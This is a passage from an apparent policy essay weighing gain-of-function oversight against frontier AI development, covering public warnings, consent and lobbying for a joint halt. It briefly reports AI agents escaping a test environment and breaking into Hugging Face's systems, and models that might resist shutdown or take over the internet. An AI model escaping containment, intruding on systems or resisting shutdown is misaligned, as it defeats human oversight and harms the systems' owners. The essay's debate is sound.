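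The American rules of 2013 also required that there be no feasible, safer way to answer "the same scientific question." Lipsitch and Galvani ask whether a safer method could bring the same benefit to public health, which is a much harder test for an experiment to pass. Making H5N1 transmissible between mammals may be the only way to learn whether it can become so, but money spent on a vaccine against all flu strains might save more lives in the next pandemic.

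Anthropic's argument for working on frontier models has the same weakness. Researchers need the most capable models to study how those models misbehave, but such study is only one way to lower the risk from AI. The company would have to show that safer ways achieve less.

The philosopher Michael Selgelid treats acceptability as a matter of degree in *Gain-of-Function Research* (2016), an ethical analysis commissioned by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. He asks how important the research question is, whether the benefits are proportionate to the risks, and how far researchers can reduce and manage those risks. He also asks whether the risks and benefits are shared fairly, whether the decision is democratic and based on evidence, and whether other countries have had a part in it. A study that does better on these criteria is easier to justify,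 and the more dangerous the study, the better it ought to do.

Judging projects on a scale is more realistic than using a list of requirements that nobody fully meets. But it gives less protection than a threshold, because a reviewer who likes a project can let its strengths make up for its weaknesses. Lipsitch and Galvani's test prevents this, since an important experiment still fails if a safer one would bring the same benefit.

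### Numerical limits on risk

Some industries state in advance how much risk is too much, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) collects examples. American aviation rules say that failures that prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should happen less than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators consider a member of the public's risk of death unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between these limits, a plant must keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

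We can apply the British limits to Lipsitch and Inglesby's virus estimates. With about 7.2 billion people alive in 2014, 2,000 expected deaths would mean that each person had about a one in 3.6 million chance of dying because of one laboratory-year of work, which is below the lower limit. But 1.4 million expected deaths would mean a chance of about one in 5,000, twice the level that British regulators call unacceptable. The range of estimates is too wide to show whether the laboratory's work would be acceptable under these limits.

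Evan Hubinger's estimate for AI is much further from acceptable. A chance above 10 percent within a decade is roughly 1 percent a year, a hundred times the upper nuclear limit, although his estimate covers a whole industry and the limit applies to one plant. Even so, this comparison understates the gap, because it is based only on each person's own chance of dying. Many regulators also set limits by the number of deaths, and require accidents that would kill many people to be much rarer.

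Koessler and colleagues found in 2024 that AI companies had set no clear limits of this kind. Instead, the companies' policies named capabilities that would require stronger safeguards. Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies decide how much risk is acceptable and use that limit to choose those capabilities. They advise against relying on the limit alone, because estimates of AI risk are too unreliable. They add that regulators have more legitimate authority than companies to set the limits.

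Fixing a limit on risk in advance prevents a company from deciding afterwards that whatever risk it has found is acceptable. But as Koessler and colleagues point out, it also gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate. The H5N1 dispute shows how widely estimates can differ. If the limit had been one pandemic per million laboratory-years, Fouchier's laboratory would have met it by his own calculation, but exceeded it by a factor of at least a hundred according to his critics. So a limit is of little use unless someone with no stake in the work estimates the risk.

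### Two pauses

Outsiders first reviewed the H5N1 work after the teams had made the viruses. In late 2011 the editors of *Science* and *Nature*, where the teams had submitted their papers, consulted the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the American government but had no legal power over the papers. The board recommended publishing them without the details that it feared someone might use to cause harm. In March 2012 it reversed itself and supported full publication of revised versions, unanimously for one paper and by 12 votes to 6 for the other.

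In January 2012, during the controversy, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues agreed that for 60 days they would not make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals or experiment with live versions that already spread between ferrets. These rival researchers voluntarily extended the pause, which lasted about a year and gave officials time to write rules.

But the researchers also decided when the pause ended. Three leading members of the group called for work to resume, saying that the conditions for it "have been met in some countries" and were close to being met in others. In January 2013 all the original signers and one newcomer declared the pause over. NIH had shown them its draft rules in December but did not issue the final version until February 21. The people with the most to gain from resuming had judged that it was safe, and the same problem arose over who should decide when the Catholic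 bishops' permission had expired.

The pause was relatively easy to arrange because a few dozen people could agree on it, none of them was giving up a market, and stopping for 60 days did them little harm. Some also shared a funder. According to *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*, Fouchier's and Kawaoka's studies were both subcontracts under a single NIH grant, so if NIH had wanted both teams to stop, it would not have had to negotiate an agreement between them.

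The government used this power in October 2014, after its own laboratories had mishandled anthrax and found forgotten vials of smallpox. It stopped funding experiments that could be expected to make influenza or the coronaviruses SARS and MERS more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals through the air. The halt covered every federal agency, so researchers could not apply to another one instead. An agency could make an exception only if the work was urgently necessary for public health or national security.

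Scientists disagreed about whether such a halt was needed. The Cambridge Working Group wanted to curtail the creation of potential pandemic viruses until there was a credible, quantitative assessment of the risks and benefits. Scientists for Science, which included Fouchier and Kawaoka, answered that the work was safe and essential, and that its benefits were hard to assess because discoveries are often unexpected. That is true of most research, but without an estimate of the benefits, nobody can claim with confidence that they outweigh the risk of a pandemic.

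The funding pause was to last until the government adopted a new policy, so any delay held up the people who wanted to continue their research. The advisory board had approved a plan for overseeing dangerous research in June 2007, but the government adopted no policy for almost five years, until the H5N1 papers prompted it to act. *Zika Virus Focuses the Gain-of-Function Debate* points out that no experiments were on hold during those years. The paper also warns that a long moratorium could prevent important work or drive it elsewhere. The 2014 pause lasted more than three years, even though scientists were pressing for a decision. During that time the government held public meetings, paid a private contractor for a risk-benefit analysis and asked its advisory board for recommendations.

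### Review before the experiment

The Department of Health and Human Services ended its part of the pause in December 2017 and introduced a new review process. If a project was likely to create an enhanced pathogen capable of causing a pandemic, experts from across the department had to review it before NIH could fund it. They could block a project that NIH wanted to fund, but their approval did not require NIH to fund it.

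Some researchers objected that nobody can know what an experiment will produce until it is done. Epstein answers that it makes no sense to finish an experiment to find out whether it should have been allowed. The reviewers had to rely on what scientists could reasonably anticipate. A company about to train a more capable AI model faces the same difficulty, because it can't test the model's abilities until it has done some training.

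The 2017 criteria required that the new pathogen be a credible source of a future pandemic. Epstein calls an earlier version of this requirement the "No Blue Sky" principle, because it forbids researchers to build a pathogen they have merely imagined. If nature would almost certainly never produce the pathogen, people would be in danger from it only because of the research, and would have almost no other need for defenses against it. The principle follows from the net-effect justification, since an act cannot lower a risk that is already close to zero. The policy that was to replace these rules in 2024 left the principle out, although it still required that the benefits justify the risk.

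The larger failure was that hardly any projects reached the reviewers, who considered four in about seven years. They approved two with changes, allowed only the safer parts of the third and rejected the fourth, so the review did affect what scientists could do. But in a survey of biosafety professionals, 63 of 361 said their institutions did research that might create such pathogens. Epstein concludes that either many respondents misunderstood the definition or the system was missing most of this research.

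Part of the trouble was how to define gain-of-function research. NIH decided that coronavirus research it funded at the Wuhan Institute of Virology did not need the special review, but it required in advance that the researchers stop and report if an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. In 2021 Senator Rand Paul and Anthony Fauci, who headed the NIH institute for infectious diseases, argued over whether this was gain-of-function research. Paul used the term for any work that made a virus more harmful, and Fauci used it only for work that required review. NIH says that the viruses in the project were too different from the one that caused COVID-19 to have been its source, and there is no definitive evidence of where the pandemic began. But the argument showed that a review can do little to reassure the public if the funding agency decides which research gets reviewed.

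Secrecy made this worse. *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation* (Inglesby and Lipsitch, 2020) recommended that the government publish each review before the work began and have a senior official sign off on every approval. Outsiders could then have challenged a decision in time to prevent the experiment.

### From review to prohibition

In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend research that might be dangerous gain-of-function work and to write a stricter policy. The suspension affected 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Tuberculosis is treatable and spreads slowly, so it is unlikely to cause a sudden pandemic.

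The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, published on July 20, 2026, bans federal funding for research that could seriously harm society and has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, such as greater transmissibility or the revival of an extinct pathogen. If it is unclear whether a project falls under the ban, a single independent body must review it first. The 2025 suspension continues until that body exists and agencies have issued detailed guidance. The policy gave them 90 days, until October 2026, to set up the body and 120 days, until November, to issue the guidance.

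Some of its terms address the earlier failures. Scientists must state in writing whether their work could be dangerous, and the review body may check up to a quarter of the denials each year. The body's members must have no conflicts of interest and must report publicly on their recommendations. Scientists and institutions that break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

Under the policy, research whose benefits do not outweigh its risks should not take place "in any circumstance." Under a footnote, officials must weigh the possible medical benefits against the harm to society, so they have to judge the consequences before they know whether the ban applies, even though its wording resembles a deontological constraint. The policy also sets no numerical limit. Research counts as potentially dangerous if experts would expect a dangerous outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood,"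 and they may disagree about what is trivial.

Lipsitch, who had long wanted stricter rules, told reporters that this policy could prove too lax or too strict in practice. The American Society for Microbiology objected that a broad ban would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer told CIDRAP that the country should invest in safer facilities and training instead (*Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). Both concerns are reasonable, because a vague ban can stop harmless work on tuberculosis and still let a determined virologist argue that a riskier project falls outside it.

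Privately funded research remains the largest gap in the policy. Institutions that receive federal life-science funding must report dangerous work paid for by others, but the government cannot stop that work by withholding a grant. According to the policy, stopping it would take new legislation. Frontier AI is normally funded privately, so a government has no grant to withhold from most of the work. Outside evaluators, even ones placed inside an AI company, can stop a project only if the company or the law gives them that power.

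## Warning the public

The simplest reason to ask AI companies to warn the public is that restraining privately funded AI research requires a law, and voters are unlikely to demand one against a danger they have never heard of. Rob Bensinger made a more demanding argument in the spring of 2026. He has spent 13 years at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. He wrote that building a product that massively endangers everyone is by default "an incredibly evil sort of thing to do." He argued that a company can't begin to justify it without doing a truly excellent job of raising the loudest alarm possible, along with dozens of other things.

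On this view, a company's case for risking a catastrophe is worth considering only if the company warns the public, and even a good warning is not enough to justify the risk.

Bensinger was answering a defender of Anthropic who thought he judged the company too harshly. He agreed that Anthropic does very well compared with an ordinary corporation, which mentions the dangers of its product only when the law requires it. He also thought Anthropic was more candid than OpenAI. But he saw no reason to set the standard that low for a company whose product might kill everyone.

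### How loud a warning has to be

Anyone who looks can find alarming sentences in what AI companies publish. Bensinger asks what a person who knows nothing about the subject would learn from a company's average statement, weighting each statement by how visible the company tries to make it. Suppose a company promotes one frank essay warning of the danger to 1 million people, and ten cheerful product announcements to 5 million people each. The warning is one of eleven statements, or 9 percent, but its share weighted by audience is 1 million out of 51 million, or 2 percent.

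Bensinger parodied Anthropic's average message as a happy announcement that its latest model is its most aligned yet, with a remark that AI has costs as well as benefits. He pointed out that Anthropic's home page has no urgent banner describing the danger in plain words and asking readers to write to their member of Congress. He also wanted the company to check every post for any hint that it has the danger under control, because he thinks false reassurance does more harm than ordinary bad publicity.

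A successful company makes so many announcements that an occasional frank essay will hardly change their average message. To pass the test, the company would have to attach the warning to its product, as cigarette makers do on every packet. The law forces cigarette makers to do this, which suggests that few companies would volunteer. But Bensinger says that a company could meet his standard while still believing it has a real chance of solving alignment.

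### Anthropic's record up to early 2026

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, along with hundreds of scientists, signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. They agreed that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement was highly visible because newspapers around the world reported it and extinction is easy to understand. But it did not mention that some of the signers were building systems that might pose this risk, and it included no specific proposal.

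Two months later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, testified to American senators. According to CNN's *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic announce industry group to promote safe AI* (2023), he was especially worried about misuse, and said that within two to three years AI might help people who lack the expertise to build biological weapons do so. This warning was about criminals using AI, not about AI that nobody controls. Bensinger complains that Amodei has described long-term risks to lawmakers as "abstract and distant" and suggested approaching them indirectly, by working on more imminent ones. He argues that nobody who expects extremely powerful AI as soon as Amodei does can honestly call its dangers distant.

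In a 2025 onstage interview, Amodei said he saw a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly." The defender cited this as evidence of candor. Bensinger replied that hardly anyone outside the field knows what the phrase means, and that Amodei gave the number only because someone asked. The figure is higher than Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent, but the public learns less from it because "really, really badly" could mean anything from a dictatorship to human extinction.

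Amodei's long January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, is harder to judge. He writes about AI systems that escape control, terrorists with biological weapons and governments that use AI to seize lasting power, so anyone who reads it carefully learns that the head of an AI company considers the technology a danger to civilization. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, thought that people who skimmed it might not notice that the outcomes Amodei had in mind included the death of most of humanity. He also objected that Amodei implied Anthropic could manage the danger if it had a small lead over its rivals. Greenblatt did not believe this and expected that many of Anthropic's safety staff did not either.

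In the essay, Amodei defends his tone by arguing that, a few years earlier, some people talked about AI risk in sensational or quasi-religious terms and demanded drastic measures without the evidence to justify them, which provoked a backlash. If he is right, the most alarming warning may not be the most persuasive. He also puts the risk lower than MIRI does, and honesty doesn't oblige him to repeat an estimate he rejects. These are good reasons for a calm tone, but they don't justify leaving the worst outcome deep inside a long essay, since a company can also describe it calmly on its home page.

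### Executives who debate and employees who speak

One critic on LessWrong asked for more than statements. He thought anyone making billions by building something they believe could kill everyone should publicly debate a serious opponent at least once, such as a Nobel laureate in their field who thinks the work should stop.

Another user thought it enough for a company's researchers to answer the objections. He imagined a king who gives his people a new vaccine although a council predicts disaster. He argued that if the vaccine is sound, it makes no difference whether the king defends it in person, and that the king has every reason to get it right because he takes it too. The critic answered that politicians often adopt policies that hurt themselves along with everyone else, and that high stakes usually make rationalizing more tempting. He also wanted the people who hold the power to explain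 themselves to those they endanger. A debate would make an executive state his safety plan and take follow-up questions, which he can avoid in an essay, even though a debate could not prove that the plan works.

Some employees have been blunter than their employers. In 2025 an Anthropic employee who works on making the models more capable wrote on LessWrong that a sane civilization would not permit the present course of AI development. The employee was about 70 percent confident that a global moratorium of a few decades would be better than the status quo, provided that it also covered improvements to hardware and algorithms. The employee still thought the work did more good than harm because it gave Anthropic influence, but would probably have quit if large numbers of people at other companies had felt the same way. Saying such things inside Anthropic had not caused the employee much trouble.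 But the employee did not campaign for a moratorium, preferring to prepare for a time when frightening incidents had created support for one.

In the same discussion, a researcher at Google DeepMind doubted that more such statements would matter, since scientists as eminent as Geoffrey Hinton were already making them. He would have been shocked if more than 50 employees, out of thousands, had joined in. He said that communications departments often insist on the right to edit a podcast, and that staff who embarrass the company stop getting permission to appear. Another participant replied that even 12 respected people inside one company would shift opinion there. He said that several elected officials had noticed that companies talk about risk but never ask to be shut down. He also thought that a safety researcher who appears in public on the condition that he not say how alarmed he is helps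 to falsely reassure people.

### September 2026

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI presented its new model, Astra, with the words "Welcome to the AGI era." Moments earlier, according to Cyprus Mail, the company had admitted that it was increasingly unable to control or even monitor its systems, but it did not delay the release. Over the summer, the public had also learned that OpenAI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

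Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic five days later. In posts quoted by LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026), he wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt." He added that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. If true, this is direct evidence of the gap Bensinger had inferred from the companies' publications.

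Hubinger publicly agreed and gave his estimate. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote in a personal capacity that the more senior AI developers are, the more worried they tend to be. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's center for testing AI models, said recent progress had led him to see a meaningful risk. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Coxon's post passed 150 million views within two days, and that Coxon left Anthropic two months before his shares would have vested.

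In interviews described in International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*, Coxon said that current models pose no risk of extinction because they are not intelligent enough to outsmart people. He feared systems that improve themselves faster than anyone can supervise, and said that things could be out of control by the end of 2027.

The warning reached people who had ignored earlier ones. Forlini calls it perhaps the first AI warning to reach a mainstream audience (*An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, 2026). The singer Sheryl Crow urged her followers to take it seriously, and one of Forlini's friends, an arts reporter, asked her what to do about the coming AI apocalypse. This is some evidence against the DeepMind researcher's prediction, since one resignation and a few endorsements drew more attention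 than years of statements by famous scientists. But Forlini thinks the Hugging Face break-in and worries about jobs and data centers had already made people more receptive, so the same posts might have gone unnoticed a year earlier.

Officials were less receptive. A senior Pentagon official dismissed the claim as a "doom loop," and President Trump called the alarm a "hoax" and said that any slowdown would benefit China. Chinese state media accused Amodei of using Cold War tactics to preserve an American monopoly. Several rival chief executives joined Amodei in calling for slower development, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta thought each company should set its own pace, arguing that liability for harm already gives it a strong incentive to be careful. Liability would be a weak incentive to avoid extinction, however, because nobody would be left to sue.

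Bensinger weights statements by the effort a company makes to spread them. By that measure, these events helped Anthropic less than the number of views suggests, because Anthropic did not arrange for Coxon's posts or Hubinger's reply to go viral. Amodei's essay of September 12 counts for more. He wrote in it that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet, which is a far plainer warning than "really, really badly."

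### What had changed by December

On October 26 Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. Risks take up 93 of the filing's 335 pages. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, they include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and models that might resist being shut down. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, finds that the risk section is about 69,800 words long, compared with 50,400 for the next longest among other technology companies and 15,600 for Meta.

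Anthropic's risk disclosures are among the longest warnings ever given, but they may do little to alert the public. Companies that sell shares must disclose their risks, and hardly anyone but investors and lawyers reads the result. Most of the 93 pages cover matters such as keeping staff and avoiding lawsuits. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi observes that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and that it wants to sound as much as possible like a normal company. Coxon most feared recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors, and Zvi concludes from the filing that this is the core of Anthropic's business plan.

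In November 2026 the Democrats won both houses of Congress. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that more than two dozen members of the House of Representatives formed a cross-party caucus on AI safety to help write laws and respond quickly when AI systems malfunction. One of their Democratic colleagues was revising a bill on frontier AI to add audits of recursive self-improvement.

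At the start of December these bills were still pending, and the president, who had called the danger a hoax, could veto them. Investors seemed unmoved. At the height of the alarm, OpenAI was considering a funding round that would value it at $1.5 trillion, about double its previous valuation. Within three months the warnings had made AI risk a subject of ordinary politics, but they had not yet led to a federal law that could stop a company from training a dangerous model.

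### Whether a warning can amount to consent

Informed consent in medicine requires the doctor to explain the treatment, its risks and the alternatives, and the patient to understand the explanation and decide without pressure. Most importantly, the treatment does not happen if the patient refuses. A warning from an AI company provides only the explanation. Someone horrified by Coxon's posts could cancel a subscription but would still be exposed to the risk, since an AI that killed everyone would also kill people who had never used it.

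American rules for emergency research offer a closer comparison. Doctors sometimes want to test a treatment on patients who cannot consent in time, such as those unconscious after a cardiac arrest. The rules permit this if the patients' lives are in danger, existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory, and the patients themselves stand to benefit. Before the study begins, the researchers must also consult the community and publicly disclose the risks, and an independent board must approve the study. An AI company that relies on the net-effect justification similarly claims that people are already in danger and that its risky work improves their chances. But a company that only warns the public lacks the independent approval that emergency research also requires.

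A defender can fairly answer that nobody can opt out of a country's defense policy either, and that democracies settle such questions by voting. Olle Häggström's idea of democratic consent works this way. Voters cannot consent to a danger they do not know about, so a warning is necessary for this kind of consent, though not sufficient. An American company also cannot get consent from everyone at risk by informing Americans, who make up about 4 percent of them.

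### Whether people who give the warning should simply stop

Newport, a computer scientist, thinks the warnings made matters worse. In his view, Anthropic's researchers publicly claimed to be building a weapon of mass destruction that they probably can't keep from going off by accident, and then declined to stop. He accuses the companies of bragging about it and welcomes a call to boycott their consumer products.

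A company that has warned the public of a danger cannot later plead ignorance of it, and it must explain why it continues. But whether it should stop still depends on how large the risk would be if it did, which the warning does not establish.

If the public is harsher on a company that admits the danger than on one that runs the same risk in silence, companies will learn to keep quiet. Critics can avoid this by condemning a company for what it builds while giving it credit for admitting the danger.

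### Whether the alarm is a sales pitch

In June 2026, three months before Coxon's resignation, OpenAI and Anthropic were warning about recursive self-improvement, and each had just filed a preliminary application to list its shares. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic ramp up AI warnings as competition heats up* reports that David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's top AI adviser, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to bring about regulation that would sideline its competitors. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI hype, called the companies' talk of a possible slowdown "pre-IPO marketing" in response to a public backlash.

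*Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, reports further criticism of the companies' September warnings. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the financial data firm PitchBook, thought the companies were presenting themselves as the safest investment and using safety to keep out smaller rivals. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, objected that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, such as the use of AI in war. Conrad Stosz, a former head of the government's testing center, noted that the companies were not asking for more oversight from that center. They wanted to set their own terms for audits and choose the auditors.

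In partial response, an Anthropic spokesperson said the company had called for regulation for several years, and an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to a recent pause in training. Coxon gave up his shares, so he could not profit from a higher valuation. Hubinger admitted that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, which would be an odd way to promote a product. But investors kept offering money, so such an admission may hurt a company less than one would expect.

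A warning can be true whatever the motive behind it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over similar fears, thinks the danger is real but that the companies' statements weaken the political will to address it. What a company asks for when it warns is useful evidence of whether the warning is marketing. A request for audits by a firm of its own choosing may serve its business very well, but critics have much less reason to call the warning marketing if the company asks for a law that would stop its own next model.

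### Whether the public can act on it

Forlini complains that Coxon gave his readers nothing to do. Coxon did not identify a project to shut down, produce emails showing leaders ignoring danger, or propose a law. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear," and expected bad policy to result. Forlini credits Coxon for giving up his shares and for making it easier for other researchers to speak without proving everything first.

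Part of this criticism is wrong about what kind of evidence to expect. Coxon's main claim was about what AI developers believe, and Hubinger and Marks confirmed it within a day. And no one can produce emails about a disaster that future systems might cause. Coxon also told interviewers that he favored costly steps such as a temporary ban on making models more capable. But that suggestion spread less widely than the sentence about everyone dying, and frightened readers who don't know what to do next will probably just stay frightened.

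A company can give a much better warning than a departing employee, because it has the facts. It could say which abilities it expects its next models to have, which of those it would find alarming, and which bill it wants readers to support. Bensinger's imagined banner would meet this objection by asking people to write to Congress.

### Whether alarm attracts competitors

Anyone who warns that a technology could overpower humanity also tells people that it may soon be very powerful. Some people, including Anthropic's founders, have already become competitors because they feared AGI in someone else's hands. The defender who argued with Bensinger directly blamed MIRI's early warnings for the present race. Bensinger called this a myth. He said that MIRI had been extremely cautious for more than 20 years about any message that might speed up AI development, and he doubted that MIRI had sped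 it up on balance.

This objection carried more weight when few people thought AGI was possible. By late 2026 AI companies were seeking valuations above $1 trillion, and rivals did not need Hubinger's post to learn that AI might become powerful. What the warning emphasizes probably matters more. "Nobody knows how to control this" gives a competitor little reason to hurry, whereas "whoever builds this first will dominate the world" gives it a strong one. Bensinger accuses Amodei of having stressed the race with China earlier and more loudly than any other head of an AI company. OpenAI's message in June 2026 had a similar defect. It presented automated AI research both as something that might require a global slowdown and as a goal the company expected to reach by March 2028.

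### What the public says about the risk

Americans were uneasy about AI well before Coxon's posts. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 adults how they felt about the growing use of AI in daily life. Half were more concerned than excited, and 10 percent were more excited than concerned.

Two other surveys that year covered the choice between speed and safety. In the spring, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, surveyed 3,128 adults. Eighty percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development, and 9 percent preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. In the fall, the Future of Life Institute asked 2,000 adults about superhuman AI. Sixty-four percent thought nobody should develop it, either ever or until it is proven safe and controllable, and 5 percent supported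 fast, unregulated development. The institute campaigns against superintelligence and chose the wording, but Gallup also found that most people favored safety over speed.

Lau and colleagues report that more than half of the voters in a November 2026 NBC exit poll said AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. The question combined the two subjects, so the results don't distinguish voters angry about a data center's electricity use from those afraid of extinction.

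These answers make it hard to claim that the American public accepts the risk. But the pollsters didn't ask people about the net-effect justification. They would have to ask whether a company may build a system with a 15 percent chance of killing everyone if a rival would otherwise build one with a 30 percent chance. Some people who want no superhuman AI might reluctantly say yes, and others might say the government should stop both companies. Until someone asks, a developer cannot claim the public's permission on the grounds that its work lowers the total risk.

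### How much a warning achieves

Warning the public contributes more to making companies answerable than the other three purposes a condition might serve. In the fall of 2026, voters, legislators and reporters began asking AI companies to justify themselves, which they could not have done without knowing what the developers believed. The people at risk had begun to seek the power to refuse, which they still lacked.

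It is much less certain that the warnings lowered the risk. Attention, a caucus and pending bills may lead to a law that lowers it, but the break-in at Hugging Face would have produced some of the same pressure even if Coxon had said nothing.

A warning is evidence of sincerity roughly in proportion to what the person loses by giving it. Coxon lost his shares by giving his. The law required Anthropic's pages of risk factors, which also give the company some protection if investors later sue. A banner on its home page asking Congress to stop its next model would be far more convincing, because no ordinary company would want one there.

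A warning is least useful as evidence that a company has looked for a safer alternative. Amodei can warn of a swarm that takes over the internet without having tried to prevent Anthropic or its rivals from building one. If he would rather have governments stop them all, he also has to ask for that and use some of Anthropic's money and influence to get it.

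## Lobbying for a halt

A company that relies on the net-effect justification says it builds dangerous AI because others will build it anyway. A joint halt would remove that reason, because its rivals would stop too. The company should therefore want everyone to stop, including itself. If it doesn't, it must have some other reason for building, which it should disclose.

The company might believe that a halt is impossible, or that a botched attempt would leave everyone in more danger. These are claims about politics, and if they are true, the net-effect justification still holds. But if the company wants to build AI for the sake of cures and economic growth, it is no longer relying on that justification.

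### Karnofsky's worry about partial pauses

Holden Karnofsky wrote in 2023, before he joined Anthropic, that if it were all up to him, the world would pause. He put the chance of misaligned AI running the world at between 10 and 90 percent if people built very advanced AI soon without changing their approach much. His pause would cover better chips and algorithms as well as larger models, with regulation to enforce it worldwide. It would end only when developers knew how to go further with negligible risk of catastrophe, which he thought might take decades.

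He was much less sure about campaigning for this, because campaigners might get a partial pause instead. If only some countries stopped, researchers could move to the others. If a law banned large training runs but let chips and algorithms keep improving, progress might jump when the ban ended. And if a law had enough loopholes, the developers who worried most would obey it while the rest kept going.

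Karnofsky was open to some partial pauses. He thought it would probably be good if Congress, with broad public support, banned training runs larger than the current ones, even before other countries agreed to anything, but that it would be bad if a president ordered a pause that officials barely enforced and the next president would probably cancel. He had little confidence in either opinion and no settled view on whether he should campaign for any particular policy, though he thought somebody should. He also worried that people might mistake his silence for opposition.

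That worry was justified. Lawmakers can't distinguish people who would welcome a halt but doubt it will happen from people who don't want one. If everyone in the first group waits for others to show they are ready, nobody will.

### Asking for a rule one does not follow

A company that asks governments to stop everyone while it carries on building may look hypocritical without being so. Its position is similar to that of a rich woman who campaigns for higher taxes on the rich while paying only what she owes. Most people wouldn't call her a hypocrite. Her own donation would hardly change the budget, and she never said that rich people should donate. She wants a rule that binds everyone, and she is willing to obey it.

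An AI company can make the same argument. If stopping alone would achieve little and a law would achieve a great deal, the company can consistently support the law and keep building until it passes. But the woman doesn't endanger anyone by keeping her money. A closer comparison is a factory owner who campaigns for a ban on dumping poison in the river but keeps dumping his own because he would otherwise lose customers to cheaper rivals. He isn't a hypocrite either if he would obey the ban. But the people downstream can still complain that he is poisoning them, and his campaigning is no defense against that complaint.

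We would start to doubt the woman's sincerity if she paid for advertisements against a tax bill, or if she praised the principle but rejected every draft as fatally flawed. Similarly, a company can reasonably decline to stop alone, but it is unreasonable for it to oppose rules that would stop everyone, or to tell lawmakers that such rules are hopeless without having tried to get them passed.

### What a joint halt is worth

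In the earlier example, the risk of catastrophe was 29.25 percent if the company took part in the race and 30 percent if it abstained alone. Suppose a joint halt would lower the risk to 5 percent. This figure is invented, like the others, and is above zero because someone might build AI in secret or the halt might break down.

If the company takes part and its lobbying raises the chance of a joint halt from 0 to 10 percent, the total risk becomes:

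0.9 × 29.25% + 0.1 × 5% = 26.8%

The lobbying lowers the risk by about 2.4 percentage points, more than three times the 0.75-point reduction from the company's taking part. On these figures, a safety-minded company would do most of its good by lobbying.

The same sum can count against the company. Perhaps officials would take the danger more seriously if a leading company gave up its business over it. Perhaps they also relax when they see a responsible company in the race. Suppose that for such reasons abstaining would create a 3 percent chance of a joint halt, and that the company forfeits this chance by taking part:

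0.97 × 30% + 0.03 × 5% = 29.25%

That is exactly the risk if the company takes part, so the benefit of taking part is gone.

| The company's choice | Chance of a joint halt | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Takes part without lobbying | 0% | 29.25% |
| Takes part and lobbies | 10% | 26.8% |
| Abstains | 0% | 30% |
| Abstains, which impresses officials | 3% | 29.25% |
| Abstains and lobbies | 12.7% | 26.8% |

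The last row gives the break-even point for a company that would lobby either way. A company whose lobbying would have a 10 percent chance of success from inside the industry should leave only if the chance would be better than 12.7 percent from outside. Nobody can estimate political chances that precisely, but the company can't just assume that it has more influence as a competitor, because its case for staying may depend on a difference of less than three percentage points.

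Karnofsky's worry can be included in this calculation. If a botched partial pause would raise the risk to 35 percent, it would do 5.75 points of harm, compared with 24.25 points of good from a real halt. Lobbying would then backfire only if it made the botched pause more than four times as likely as the real halt. That could happen, but on these figures the worry is more a reason to lobby for a well-designed law than to keep quiet.

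### How the companies treated actual bills

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. OpenAI opposed the bill and argued that such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic asked for amendments, got many of them, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it wasn't certain of this. Newsom vetoed the bill.

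In 2025 both chambers of New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which required developers of frontier models to have safety plans and report serious incidents. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, publicly objected that its definitions were unclear and its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents was too short. He said that companies might have no chance to correct a faulty plan before the state took action. He also warned that the state could impose multimillion-dollar fines for minor technical violations, which he called "a real risk to smaller companies." He wrote that ideally the whole country would have a single rule.

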